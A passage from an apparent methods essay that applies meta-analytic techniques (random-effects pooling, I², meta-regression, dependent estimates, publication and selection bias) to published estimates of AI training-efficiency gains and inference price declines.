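|---|---|---|---|
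| Common-effect | none | 9.6× | 5.1× to 18× |
| Random-effects, DerSimonian–Laird | 0.48 | 7.5× | 2.9× to 19× |
| Same, with Hartung–Knapp | 0.48 | 7.5× | 2.3× to 25× |
| Same, with modified Hartung–Knapp | 0.48 | 7.5× | 2.0× to 29× |
| Random-effects, Paule–Mandel | 0.28 | 7.9× | 3.4× to 18× |
| Random-effects, REML | 0.51 | 7.5× | 2.8× to 20× |
| Bayesian, prior scale 1 | averaged over | 8.0× | 2.5× to 22× |
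| Either model, interval midpoints | 0 | 13× | 7.0× to 25× |

### Which model suits AI estimates

The common-effect model suits studies that are nearly identical, such as repeated runs of a carefully controlled experiment. The five AI estimates come from much less similar studies. The 2024 study covers pre-training up to 2023, while Scher's estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covers mostly later models and concerns catching up with what others have already done, so there is no reason to expect one true rate behind both. Deeks and colleagues advise analysts never to choose between the models on the basis of a test for heterogeneity such as $Q$, and with five studies the test could easily miss real differences.

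The fixed-effects reading avoids assuming a single rate, but its target is hard to interpret for the AI estimates. In the blood pressure example, the six groups form a combined population of people in which larger groups count for more. For the AI estimates, the target would be an average of five true rates in which one regression gets 52% of the weight because its published interval is narrow, and that average has no practical use.

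Stevens objects more generally that, under this reading, the studies' variances help define what the analyst is trying to estimate. For example, the 2024 study's preprint gave a much narrower interval than the later version. Using the preprint's interval would raise the study's share of the weight from 11% to 63% and lower the pooled mean from 9.6× to 4.9×. Under the fixed-effects reading, the quantity being estimated would then be different, even though the underlying AI progress was the same.

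Rice and colleagues also defend the inverse-variance mean as a good way to test whether an effect is zero in every study. That is often the main question in genetics, but hardly anyone doubts that AI training has become more efficient.

The random-effects model has problems too. A common complaint is that it gives too much weight to imprecise studies. In medicine, imprecise studies are usually small, and small trials are more likely to exaggerate benefits. For example, several small trials suggested that magnesium helped heart attack patients, but two large trials, with 58,050 and 6,213 patients, found no benefit. Random-effects weights would shift the average toward the small trials.

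This objection is weaker for the AI estimates, because their standard errors are a poor measure of how much evidence each study has. Scher's interval, for example, is wide because it includes uncertainty about the method. The random-effects model reduces the weight of the least-squares result from 16 times Scher's to between five and six times, which seems closer to what a careful reader would choose. An analyst with reason to think the less precise estimates were biased in one direction would have to reconsider this weighting.

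A deeper objection is that the studies are not a random sample from any population. A few researchers, several of them at the same organization, published estimates that interested them, using the data they could get. Rice and colleagues point out that the random-effects model does not require literal random sampling. It requires only that the true rates be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one study's true rate to be higher than another's.

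Even this weaker condition is doubtful here. Catching up with a known result should be easier than reaching it first, so one would expect Scher's rate to be higher even before seeing the numbers. In 2025, Ho and colleagues used two methods to measure the same thing from largely the same data, so the gap between their results of 6× and 20× must come mostly from error in at least one of the methods. The random-effects model nevertheless treats the gap as a difference between two true rates. As Deeks and colleagues warn, when such biases cause the heterogeneity, the random-effects mean is right only if the biases happen to balance, which is unlikely. The formulas for both models also assume that the studies' errors are independent, which is hard to defend for two results from the same dataset.

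Some analysts set the weights by judgment instead. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency gains and gave half the weight to the one closest to the quantity of interest, a log rate of 1.17 for running open models. The other three, with log rates of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, got a sixth each. The lowest estimate covers only improvements that help equally at every scale. It came without an interval, so Tadepalli applied the relative uncertainty of the pre-training study, which gives a standard error of only about 0.03. Common-effect weighting would have given this estimate about 99% of the total weight and pulled the pooled rate down to about 1.1× a year.

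Judgment weights prevented that absurd result, and they reflect relevance, which standard errors don't measure. But Tadepalli based the range around the pooled rate on the average uncertainty of the four sources and included no between-study variance. The four rates differ more than tenfold, yet the range would have been just as wide if they had all been 0.92.

For the five-estimate example, the most defensible standard summary is the random-effects result with the modified correction, 7.5× a year with an interval from 2.0× to 29×. It allows the true rates to differ and accounts for the difficulty of estimating how much they differ from only five studies. *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2017) recommends reporting more conventional results beside a corrected one as a check. The midpoint result of 13× should also be reported here,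 since it differs from 7.5× by more than the results of any of the alternative models do.

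## Measuring and explaining the disagreement

The random-effects mean of the five training estimates is 7.5× a year, but the published values behind it range from 3× to 20×. The most widely reported measure of such disagreement is I², which Higgins and Thompson introduced in 2002. It estimates the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) reports that *Nature* ranked the 2003 paper that promoted I² as the twentieth most cited of this century, and that researchers often misread I² as the amount of disagreement.

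### A proportion, not an amount

I² starts from Cochran's Q, which averages $k-1$ if $k$ studies share one true rate, and counts any excess as real:

$$I^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}\right).$$

For the five estimates, Q is 7.01 and $k-1$ is 4, so I² is 3.01/7.01, or 43%.

Many readers would call that "moderate". As *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* (2007) recounts, Higgins and colleagues tentatively suggested the labels low, moderate and high for 25%, 50% and 75%. But *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* (2026) finds no theoretical justification for using fixed cut-offs to classify heterogeneity or choose a model. A second way of writing I² makes the problem clear:

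$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}.$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the between-study variance, 0.48 in the example, and $s^2$ is the sampling variance of a typical study, 0.63. If the true rates stayed the same but every study had enough extra data to halve its standard error, $s^2$ would fall to 0.16 and I² would rise to 75%. If every standard error doubled instead, I² would fall to 16%.

Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues showed this by simulation in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (2008). They generated artificial versions of the trials in a real meta-analysis, with larger and larger samples. The average estimate of τ² stayed the same, while I² rose to nearly 100%.

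Similarly, using the preprint's narrow interval for the 2024 study of language models instead of the later, wider one raises I² from 43% to about 72%, although all five published rates stay the same. The estimate of τ rises only from 0.69 to 0.91.

Replacing the published values with the midpoints of their intervals lowers Q to 0.8. The formula for I² then gives a negative number, which analysts report as zero. This doesn't prove that the five studies measured the same rate. The midpoints still range from 8.9× to 20×, but the intervals are so wide that sampling error alone could easily explain the differences. Five independent estimates with standard errors this large would agree this closely only about 6% of the time, which suggests that the intervals are too wide or that the estimates are not independent.

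*Basics of meta-analysis* (Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a treatment that improves a score by 50 points on average. A doctor would want to know whether the effect ranges from 40 to 60 points across populations or from 10 to 90, but an I² of 50% is compatible with either range.

*An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) points out that I² is easy to calculate and allows comparisons between meta-analyses with different kinds of outcome. Higgins and López-López defend it as a measure of inconsistency, which is roughly how little the studies' confidence intervals overlap. They also show that I² for 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine ranged from 47% to 94%, depending on the choice of formulas. For the five AI estimates, it is 43% with the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ², 31% with Paule–Mandel and 45% with REML.

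### The spread in plain units

The standard deviation of the true log rates, τ, is on the same scale as the log rates, so it describes how far apart they are. The example's τ of 0.69 means true rates typically differ from the mean by a factor of two. If the log rates follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the true rates lie between half and twice the mean, or 3.8× to 15× a year.

Suppose a developer wants to wait until a training run needs only a hundredth of today's compute. This takes 2.3 years at the mean rate of 7.5× a year, 3.5 years at 3.8× and 1.7 years at 15×. Rücker and colleagues argue that the practical importance of the differences should decide whether to pool, and the same τ may be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Being off from the mean by a factor of two is acceptable for a reader who only wants to know whether training becomes several times more efficient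 each year, but it may not be for a developer scheduling the run.

In this model, a study's "true rate" is the rate its method would give with unlimited data, so any bias in the method counts as a real difference. Part of the 0.69, such as the gap between Ho and colleagues' 6× and 20×, therefore comes from differences in method and would remain even if AI progress were uniform.

### How little five studies can show

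The Q test for the five estimates gives a P value of 14%, which doesn't rule out real differences because the test can easily miss them with so few studies. If τ is 0.69, a test on five studies of this precision would reach the usual 5% significance level only about a quarter of the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take about 40 such studies.

Most meta-analyses are far smaller than that. Half of those in the Cochrane Library include seven studies or fewer, according to von Hippel (2014), *Estimates of heterogeneity (I2) can be biased in small meta-analyses*. The test is even weaker when one estimate is much more precise than the others, as the least-squares estimate is here.

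The same shortage of data affects I², which is also biased. Analysts round negative values up to zero, so its average is above zero even when all the studies share one true rate. Von Hippel calculated that in that case it averages 13.5% with five studies and 6% with fifty. When the true value is around 50%, I² is too low on average, so no simple correction works.

Von Hippel recommends reporting a confidence interval for I² alongside or instead of the estimate. In the example, the 95% interval for τ² runs from 0 to about 6.4, which corresponds to an I² between 0% and 91% and a τ between 0 and 2.5. The estimate of a factor of two is a reasonable working figure, but the five studies barely constrain it.

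### Subgroups and meta-regression

A large τ is a reason to look for moderators, the features of studies that may explain why their results differ. The simplest approach is subgroup analysis, in which the analyst groups the studies by a moderator, such as benchmark type, pools each group separately and compares the means.

Meta-regression extends this to moderators that take many values, such as the year in which the data start:

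$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + e_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2_{\text{res}}), \quad e_i \sim N(0,v_i).$$

In this equation, $y_i$ is the log rate from study $i$ and $x_i$ is its value of the moderator. The error $e_i$ has the study's sampling variance $v_i$, and $u_i$ is the part of the study's true rate that the moderator doesn't explain. Raising $x_i$ by one unit multiplies the expected annual factor by $e^{\beta_1}$. If $x_i$ is 1 for mathematics benchmarks and 0 for all others, $\beta_1$ is the difference between the two subgroup means. Analysts often report $1-\tau^2_{\text{res}}/\tau^2$, the share of the between-study variance that the moderator explains.

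Testing $\beta_1$ shows whether subgroups differ, whereas testing each subgroup against zero can mislead. In *The Price of Progress*, the log rates of price decline are 2.46 for the AIME mathematics competition and 1.54 for the coding test SWE-bench Verified. Only the AIME interval excludes zero, but the rates differ by 0.92, and the standard error of this difference is about 1.27 if the two errors are independent. The data are therefore compatible with no difference between mathematics and coding, and with a large one in either direction.

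With few studies, a moderator that seems to explain everything can also easily mislead an analyst. An analyst who has already seen the five training estimates could label the three lower ones "structural models" and the two 20× results "fitted trends". The pooled rates are then 3.8× and 20×, and the P value for the difference is 0.01. The estimate of $\tau^2_{\text{res}}$ is zero, so the moderator appears to explain 100% of the variance.

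But there are 15 ways to divide five studies into two groups, and someone can invent a plausible label for almost any of them. If all five studies shared one true rate, the chance that at least one division would look this impressive could be as high as 16%. Testing more moderators increases the risk, and testing ten unrelated ones at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false discovery. Deeks and colleagues generally advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies. An analyst should also choose the moderators before seeing the results.

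Moderators also tend to change together, a problem that choosing them in advance doesn't solve. Scher's estimate differs from the 2024 study's in its period, its benchmarks and the stages of training it covers, and a regression on five studies can't show which of these differences matters. An analyst might find that the rate rises with the year of the data and report that progress has accelerated, when researchers had only switched to a method that gives higher estimates.

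### Comparisons within a single study

Studies that apply one method to several benchmarks, scores or groups of models provide better evidence about moderators. The researchers, data sources and usually the period stay the same, so there are fewer other explanations for differences between the estimates.

Task type is one moderator with this kind of support. Roodman and Bye report yearly cost declines of 7× to 10× for games and puzzles and 16× to 19× for mathematics. The midpoints of these ranges are 0.73 apart on the log scale, so costs for mathematics fell by about twice as large a factor each year. This gap is about as large as the typical difference between the training studies, although those studies concern compute, not price.

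Gundlach and colleagues also found a faster decline on the AIME, a mathematics exam, than on the science exam GPQA Diamond. The difference of 0.79 in log rates has a standard error of about 0.67, so it is only weak evidence that the decline is faster in mathematics. Both analyses cover very few benchmarks. Mathematics may see a faster decline because answers are easy to check and developers have trained heavily on it, or the decline may just happen to be faster on these particular tests.

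The age of the milestone, or the time since a model first reached the score, seems to matter much more. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 66% a quarter, or 75× a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7× a year. They suggest companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down.

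This could make two sound studies of the same market disagree. If the log rate falls in a straight line from 4.32 to 1.55 over those two years, the cost falls about 38-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Researchers who track the cost of reaching a score for one year after a model first reaches it would then report a rate four times as high as researchers who start a year later. The 900-fold annual decline in Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* may also be so steep partly because it was measured over only the first seven months after a model set the score.

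An analyst could use the slowdown measured in one detailed study to adjust other estimates to a common age, instead of trying to estimate $\beta_1$ from a handful of them. An estimate of 40× for the first year after a score is reached would become about 10× for the second year. The adjustment assumes that price declines slow in the same way on other benchmarks, so the analyst should repeat it with a weaker and a stronger slowdown.

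The estimated pace of progress also depends on how difficult the target score is, especially for training. According to Epoch AI's summary of *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, early models can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. If the target is close to the best current performance, an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it, so nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. The choice between an easy and a hard target can change the estimated pace about tenfold.

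Pace here means the halving time, or equivalently the log rate. Multiplying the log rate by ten has a much larger effect on the annual factor, raising a gain of 3× a year to 59,000×. This is how image-recognition data could produce both a believable estimate of 2.9× and an absurd one of 250,000×.

Fitting a statistical model to the whole dataset makes the estimate less dependent on any one threshold. Epoch AI's version, fitted to about a hundred image-recognition models, found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. The 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, or gains of 1.4× to 8× a year. Hernandez and Brown's earlier result, a doubling every 16 months at the accuracy of AlexNet, is well inside that range, so the data give no good reason to think the two results conflict.

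A model's license may also explain some of the disagreement among price estimates. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, the earlier analysis by Gundlach and colleagues, found that prices fell less for open-license models than for all models. The trends for open-license models also differed less across quality levels, perhaps because the price of a proprietary model also reflects its developer's pricing strategy. An analyst who pooled only estimates for open models would therefore expect a lower mean and a smaller τ.

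These comparisons suggest that, before pooling, analysts should record the type of benchmark behind each estimate, the age of the score when tracking begins and ends, the score's distance from the best performance of the time, and the licenses of the models. For training studies, they should also record the scale of compute. Few publications report all of this, but analysts can work out much of it when the underlying data are public.

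### When to stop pooling

Moderators can explain differences between studies' results only when the studies address the same question. Zhu calculated several price indices from the same records and stresses that each index applies to a different question.

Zhu's matched-model log rate is 0.07 and Roodman and Bye's threshold rate is 2.56. Their mean is 1.32, or a 3.7-fold decline per year. If two customers each spend $1,000 a year on the same amount of work, then after three years the one who keeps using the same model will spend about $811 a year, and the one who always switches to the cheapest adequate model will spend about 46 cents. The mean rate would put the bill at about $19, which is wrong for both customers.

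I² can't reveal this kind of mistake. For the same mismatch between the questions, I² would be 28% if each of the two log rates had a standard error of 1.5, and 99% if each had a standard error of 0.2. Many analysts would consider 28% low enough to pool the estimates.

A better check is to imagine that both methods had perfect data on the same market over the same period. If they would still produce different estimates because they define the price differently, an average of those estimates has no clear meaning. The market of three models described earlier fails this check, since each method produced a different estimate from the same price tags. Roodman and Bye's results for games and mathematics pass because both use the same definition of the price. The difference between them comes from the tasks, and a random-effects model can describe how the rate varies between tasks.

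Economists have faced this problem before. Zhu cites a 2018 study which found that the official matched-model index for microprocessors understated the quality-adjusted price decline once companies stopped cutting the prices of existing chips. The remedy was to measure quality better, since averaging the official index with a quality-adjusted one would have kept half of the error. The problem still matters because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in its consumer price index by matched models, without a hedonic adjustment.

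Defenders of broad averages can reply that every useful statistic combines unlike things. A consumer price index covers both bread and haircuts. Roodman and Bye's 13× is an average over five benchmarks, and the OECD's index covers several types of AI. Someone budgeting for a mixture of tasks, without knowing exactly which ones, needs a broad average.

This is a good argument, provided that the analyst states what the average represents and chooses weights to match. Giving games and mathematics equal weight produces a decline of about 12× a year. Putting three-quarters of the weight on games gives 10×, and putting three-quarters on mathematics gives about 14×. Inverse-variance weights would instead give the most weight to the benchmark with the most precise estimate, and that precision is unrelated to how people use AI.

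Stating the target may also change the calculation. Suppose an analyst wants the total bill of a group of customers who at first spend half their money on models they never replace and half on the cheapest adequate model. The matched-model and threshold results are both relevant, but the analyst should add the two bills instead of averaging the log rates. After one year the first half of the bill has fallen to 93% of its starting value and the second half to 8%, so the total has fallen about twofold, whereas averaging the log rates would give 3.7-fold. In the second year the total falls by only about 13%, because almost all the remaining spending is on models that customers never replace.

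## Estimates that share data and estimates that are never reported

Standard pooling formulas assume that the errors in different estimates are independent and that the published results are a fair sample of what researchers found or could have found. Estimates of AI progress violate both assumptions, because most of them draw on a few shared databases and some trends are much more likely than others to end up in a study.

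### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose two studies each estimate a log rate with a standard error of 0.5. If their errors are independent, they often offset each other, and the average has a standard error of 0.35. If the second study is a copy of the first, the average still has a standard error of 0.5. The usual formula gives 0.35 in both cases.

For $m$ estimates with the same variance $v$, and a correlation $\rho$ between the errors of any two, the variance of the average is

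$$\frac{v}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Standard pooling sets $\rho$ to zero. With five estimates and a correlation of 0.5, the bracket equals 3, so the true standard error is 1.7 times the reported one, and the five estimates contain as much information as about 1.7 independent ones.

Shared errors also make estimates look more consistent than they should. If all five estimates have the same true rate and equal standard errors, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors lowers the expected value of Cochran's Q from 4 to 2, which biases the estimate of between-study variance downward. This may be why the midpoints of the five training intervals agree so closely. Independent estimates would agree that closely only about 6% of the time, compared with about 19% for estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

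Readers can make the same mistake when they compare estimates informally. In a review, Epoch AI says of several approaches that all suggest fast gains in training efficiency, "I doubt that's just a coincidence". The approaches differ, but three of the five estimates come from studies led by the review's author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams with separate data.

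### Shared databases

Two organizations supply most of the data in this literature. Epoch AI collects benchmark scores and estimates how much compute developers used to train each model. Artificial Analysis tests models and records their prices.

| Study | Source of capability scores | Source of prices or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price milestones | mostly Artificial Analysis, some Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis for 27 of 36 prices, Epoch AI for 9 |
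| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, training | Epoch AI's benchmark collection | Epoch AI |
| Scher, training | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI |
| Whitfill and colleagues, training | METR's tests and other benchmarks | OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI |

An error in a shared database can affect every study that uses it. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. Scher found and corrected them. If a second researcher had used the same records without checking them, the two inflated results would have seemed to confirm each other.

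The training studies share models as well as databases. Whitfill et al. and Ho et al. both used the Llama 3.1 family to estimate how much extra compute improves a model. In both calculations, a lower estimate of that effect gives a higher estimate of the rate of software progress, so both results are too high if Llama 3.1 gained unusually little from extra compute.

The price studies overlap less than the table suggests. Epoch AI's price series end in February 2025, and the prices that Gundlach and colleagues used start in April 2024, so they overlap by only about ten months. But some observations within the second study also depend on each other. Its 138 prices on GPQA Diamond come from 93 models, because each price change counts as a new observation. A model's repeated prices share one benchmark score and any error in it, but the regression treats all 138 as independent, so the published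 interval may be too narrow.

### Twenty-one series from 36 prices

Epoch AI's price study has the clearest overlap in data between estimates. Epoch AI fitted 21 trends, one for each milestone score. Together, the trends use 119 points but only 36 distinct prices, so each price appears more than three times on average.

The last point in a short series strongly affects its slope, and many of the series end with the same few models. Phi 4 is the last point in nine series, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B in six and Gemini 2.0 Flash in four. An error in the price of Phi 4 would therefore change nine of the 21 trends in the same direction.

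Two of the series are identical. One tracks the price of matching GPT-4o on MATH-500, and the other tracks it on MATH level 5, a harder set of problems from the same collection. Both contain the same four models on the same dates, with the price falling from $7.50 to $0.26, $0.13 and finally $0.12. The fitted decline in each is about 700-fold a year, near the top of the published range. An analyst who pooled all 21 rates would count this steep decline twice.

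Epoch AI reported the range of the trends and a median of 50× a year instead of pooling them, which is a reasonable way to describe them. A meta-analysis that treated the 21 rates as independent inputs would produce far too narrow an interval. If the average correlation between the rates were 0.5, they would be worth about two independent estimates, and the correct standard error would be 3.3 times what the usual formula gives.

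### Choosing one estimate or averaging

The simplest remedy is to keep one estimate per dataset. This removes the double counting, but the pooled mean can depend heavily on which estimate the analyst keeps. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study contributes two results to the five-estimate example, 6× from model families and 20× from least squares. The pooled mean is 4.3× if only the 6× result is kept and 7.6× if only the 20× result is kept. The analyst needs to choose a defensible rule, such as always keeping the result that the researchers prefer, before seeing how it affects the mean.

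The alternative is to average the dependent estimates first and pool the average with the other studies. The two log rates, 1.79 and 3.00, average 2.39, or 11× a year. With standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the variance of this average is

$$\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2+2\rho s_1 s_2}{4}.$$

Nobody has published the correlation between the two estimates' errors, so the analyst has to assume one. The errors should be strongly correlated because the two methods were applied to largely the same models, and 0.8 is a common default. With standard errors of 0.82 and 0.44, the variance of the simple average is then (0.67 + 0.20 + 0.58)/4 = 0.36, and its standard error is 0.60. Assuming independence would give a standard error of 0.47.

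Pooling this average with the other three estimates gives a mean log rate of 1.81, or 6.1× a year, with a 95% interval from 2.7× to 14×. Q is 2.8, just below its 3 degrees of freedom, so the estimated between-study variance τ² is zero. The table compares this result with the other options, using the DerSimonian–Laird method for all of them.

| Treatment of the 6× and 20× results | Pooled mean | 95% interval | τ² |
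|---|---|---|---|
| Both kept, as if independent | 7.5× | 2.9× to 19× | 0.48 |
| Only 6× kept | 4.3× | 1.7× to 11× | 0 |
| Only 20× kept | 7.6× | 2.2× to 26× | 0.80 |
| Averaged, correlation 0 | 6.7× | 3.1× to 15× | 0.06 |
| Averaged, correlation 0.8 | 6.1× | 2.7× to 14× | 0 |
| Averaged, correlation 1 | 5.9× | 2.6× to 14× | 0 |

The assumed correlation hardly matters here. The mean falls from 7.5× mainly because the 2025 study's share of the weight drops from 55% to 47% and its precise 20× result no longer dominates its 6× result.

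Removing double counting should widen the interval, and it does in the common-effect model, where the standard error rises from 0.32 to 0.41. The interval narrows in the random-effects model because averaging also hides the gap between 6× and 20×, which accounted for much of the measured disagreement. That gap is evidence about how much the choice of method matters, since sampling error alone would produce one this large only about 2.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.8. A τ² of zero therefore doesn't show that the methods agree, and the modified Hartung–Knapp interval, 1.6× to 23×, is a safer summary.

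Even when one result is much more precise than the other, a plain average is better than the statistically optimal weights. At a correlation of 0.8, the optimal weights are −33% for the 6× result and 133% for the 20× result, which gives a combined estimate of 30×, higher than both. This would be the best estimate if both methods were unbiased and the correlation were exactly right, but neither assumption is safe here.

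### Models for many dependent estimates

With more data, an analyst can keep every estimate and include the dependence in the model. A multilevel model divides the differences between true rates into two parts:

$$y_{ij}=\mu+u_j+w_{ij}+e_{ij}.$$

In this model, $y_{ij}$ is estimate $i$ from group $j$, where a group might be a dataset or a research team. The term $u_j$ is shared by the whole group, $w_{ij}$ is specific to the single estimate, and $e_{ij}$ is sampling error. Separating the variances of $u_j$ and $w_{ij}$ requires several groups with several estimates each. In the five-estimate example, only one study contributes more than one estimate. Epoch AI's 21 price series would offer more data, but they don't form separate groups, because Phi 4 links series from four different benchmarks. The basic model also treats sampling errors within a group as independent, so the analyst still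 has to supply their correlation.

Robust variance estimation, which Hedges, Tipton and Johnson introduced in 2010, avoids the need to know the correlation. The analyst chooses approximate weights $a_{ij}$, calculates the weighted mean and estimates its variance from how far each group actually lies from that mean:

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sum_j\bigl(\sum_i a_{ij}(y_{ij}-\hat\mu)\bigr)^2}{\bigl(\sum_j\sum_i a_{ij}\bigr)^2}.$$

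The formula adds up the deviations within a group before squaring them. If a group's estimates are all too high, their deviations have a large sum and the variance rises, as it should.

The original method needs dozens of groups, because it underestimates the variance when there are only a few. A small-sample correction enlarges the deviations from the mean, since the mean was estimated from the same data. It also calculates the degrees of freedom the data provide, and a common rule is not to trust the result if there are fewer than four. Treating the five estimates as four groups gives a mean of 5.7× with 2.2 degrees of freedom. The corrected interval runs from about 1× to 34×, so whether it excludes zero progress (1×) depends on rounding.

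Even this assumes that the four groups are independent. Three of them use Epoch AI's data, and merging those three would leave only two groups from which to estimate a variance.

Independent data would help more than any of these corrections, but some disagreement would remain. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* reports an experiment in which 146 research teams estimated the same causal effect. Differences between teams were often about as large as the sampling uncertainty. If the two sources of error are equally large and independent, the full standard error is 1.4 times the reported one. The teams agreed more when they had less freedom in cleaning and preparing the data. Researchers who all start from Epoch AI's prepared data may likewise agree more than they would if each built their own dataset.

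### Tests for missing studies

Publication bias occurs when the chance that a result is published depends on the result itself. The classic case is a small drug trial that finds no benefit and is never published. The published trials then exaggerate the benefit, and pooling them produces an inflated estimate that looks precise.

The usual first check for unreported estimates is a funnel plot, which shows each estimate against its standard error, with the most precise studies at the top. Without bias, imprecise studies scatter widely but evenly on both sides of the mean, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with weak results are missing, one of the funnel's bottom corners is empty.

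Egger's test, from 1997, replaces the visual check with a regression weighted by precision:

$$y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1 s_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard error of estimate $y_i$. A clearly nonzero $\beta_1$ means that precise and imprecise studies have different results. Stanley and Doucouliagos's PET-PEESE method uses $\beta_0$, the predicted result of a study with no sampling error, as a corrected estimate. This first step, PET, tends to overcorrect when there is a real effect, so an analyst who finds an effect with PET switches to PEESE, which replaces $s_i$ with $s_i^2$.

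Selection models directly describe how results are filtered for publication. In one such model, results with a P value above 0.05 might have a lower chance of publication than the rest. Fitting the model estimates that chance together with the mean that best explains the published results.

The five training estimates show why these methods need more data. Egger's regression gives a slope of −1.6 with a P value of 0.36. The slope is negative because the most precise estimate is also one of the highest, the opposite of the usual pattern. PET therefore adjusts the mean upward to 27×, higher than any of the five estimates, with an interval from about 1× to 770×. Averaging the two 2025 results at a correlation of 0.8 brings the slope close to zero and the PET estimate to 6.4×, so the apparent asymmetry came from a single result.

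Analysts usually avoid these tests with fewer than ten studies, but adding more studies of this kind might not help. The tests assume that a large standard error means a small study. Scher's standard error is large because Scher included doubts about the method, so its place on a funnel plot is weak evidence of whether similar results are missing.

Selection models based on significance would also misclassify some of these results. All five published intervals exclude 1×, the value for no progress, but dividing each log rate by its standard error would label three of the five results insignificant, because the symmetrical approximation fits their lopsided intervals badly. Significance is also unlikely to determine what gets published in this field, since hardly anyone would withhold a trend just because it was not significantly different from no progress.

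### How trends get selected

The more serious selection happens before anyone writes a paper, when researchers decide which trends they can measure. A task that no AI can do has no price, so it can't enter a price series. Measured trends therefore describe the tasks that AI can do, and probably overstate progress across all the work people might want AI to do.

Epoch AI's rules for its price study narrow the selection further. A milestone needed at least four successive record-low prices, so a capability whose price fell once and then stalled was excluded. The rule probably raises the average, but Epoch AI didn't report how many milestones it excluded. Suppose the 21 published trends have a geometric mean of 50× a year and the rule excluded seven others with a geometric mean of 3×. The geometric mean of all 28 would then be about 25×.

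Tracking only record-low prices also produces a decline even when typical prices stay flat. Suppose companies release ten equally capable models, one after another, with log prices drawn at random from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5. By the tenth release, the lowest price so far is, on average, about a tenth of the typical price. Buyers can pay that lower price, so the decline is a bias only if the analyst treats it as a measure of better technology.

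Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of a similar filter, which excludes any model that an earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Removing the filter lowered their estimates by almost a factor of two. This is the best-documented selection effect in the literature, but the lower figure can't simply be treated as unbiased, because developers may have built the excluded models for other goals.

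Some selection works in the other direction. Few cheaper models match a newly reached score at first, so the four-point rule can leave that score out while its price is falling fastest. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell 31-fold a year in their highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest, so leaving out the newest and hardest scores would lower the average.

Testers also stop using old benchmarks. Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning most models score close to the maximum, it can no longer separate them, and testers move to a harder one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to challenge AI for years now become saturated within months. Ho and colleagues report that the collection behind their estimates gives priority to unsaturated benchmarks. This dropout is well documented, but nobody has measured its effect on the pooled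 rate. It probably raises the pooled rate of price decline, because Roodman and Bye found that declines slow as a score gets older, and those later, slower years are the most likely to go unmeasured.

Missing compute figures cause a similar problem in training studies, but the direction of the bias is unclear. Studies have to leave out models that have no compute estimate. If an efficient early model is missing, the series may start with a wasteful one, making progress look too fast. If an efficient recent model is missing, progress looks too slow.

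### Attention and sellers' figures

Large declines attract more attention than small ones, so researchers may be more likely to look for them, write them up and cite them. This would bias the mean upward, but there is little evidence that it happens. No register of planned analyses exists to compare with the published ones, and slow rates do get published, including Zhu's 7% a year. Attention may have more effect on which figure from a study people repeat. The 900× trend is much more memorable than the median of 50×, although both come from the same 21 lines.

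Companies that sell AI also publish figures about their own progress. OpenAI has called 40× a year a reasonable estimate of how fast the cost of a given level of intelligence has fallen. That matches Epoch AI's best-known result, so it may not be independent evidence. Sellers have a reason to prefer high numbers, but Anthropic's informal estimate for post-training is only 3× a year.

Sellers can also influence estimates of price declines less visibly, through benchmark scores. Epoch AI filled some gaps in its price study with scores that developers had reported themselves. If developers report mainly flattering results, or train their models for particular tests, the measured price decline can be too steep.

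Ho and colleagues looked for signs of gaming or selective reporting by comparing two groups of benchmarks from 2024 or later. Major developers had publicly reported scores on the first group but not on the second. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the first group, which Ho and colleagues equate to a sixth of a year of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large, with P values from 0.10 to 0.37, so the test found no significant evidence of either.

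But a bias of that size would still matter. In Ho and colleagues' main model, 0.12 units correspond to about a doubling of training compute. If only the newer of two AI models had an inflated score, a comparison one year apart would overstate the annual factor twofold, and a comparison two years apart would overstate it by about 40%.

An analyst can reduce several of these biases by fixing the list of milestones in advance and reporting all of them, including those that no cheaper model has matched. If the lowest price for reaching a score has stayed the same for a year, that is evidence of slow progress, and a statistical model that allows for unfinished series can use it. For trends that have already been selected, the best available check is to add plausible missing results, as in the example with seven slow milestones, and see how many it takes to change the conclusion.

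## Finding the estimates that drive the result

The least-squares result of 20× has about a third of the weight in the random-effects mean of 7.5× a year. To see how much the mean depends on it, an analyst can remove it and recalculate, then do the same for each of the other four estimates. An estimate is influential if removing it changes the conclusion.

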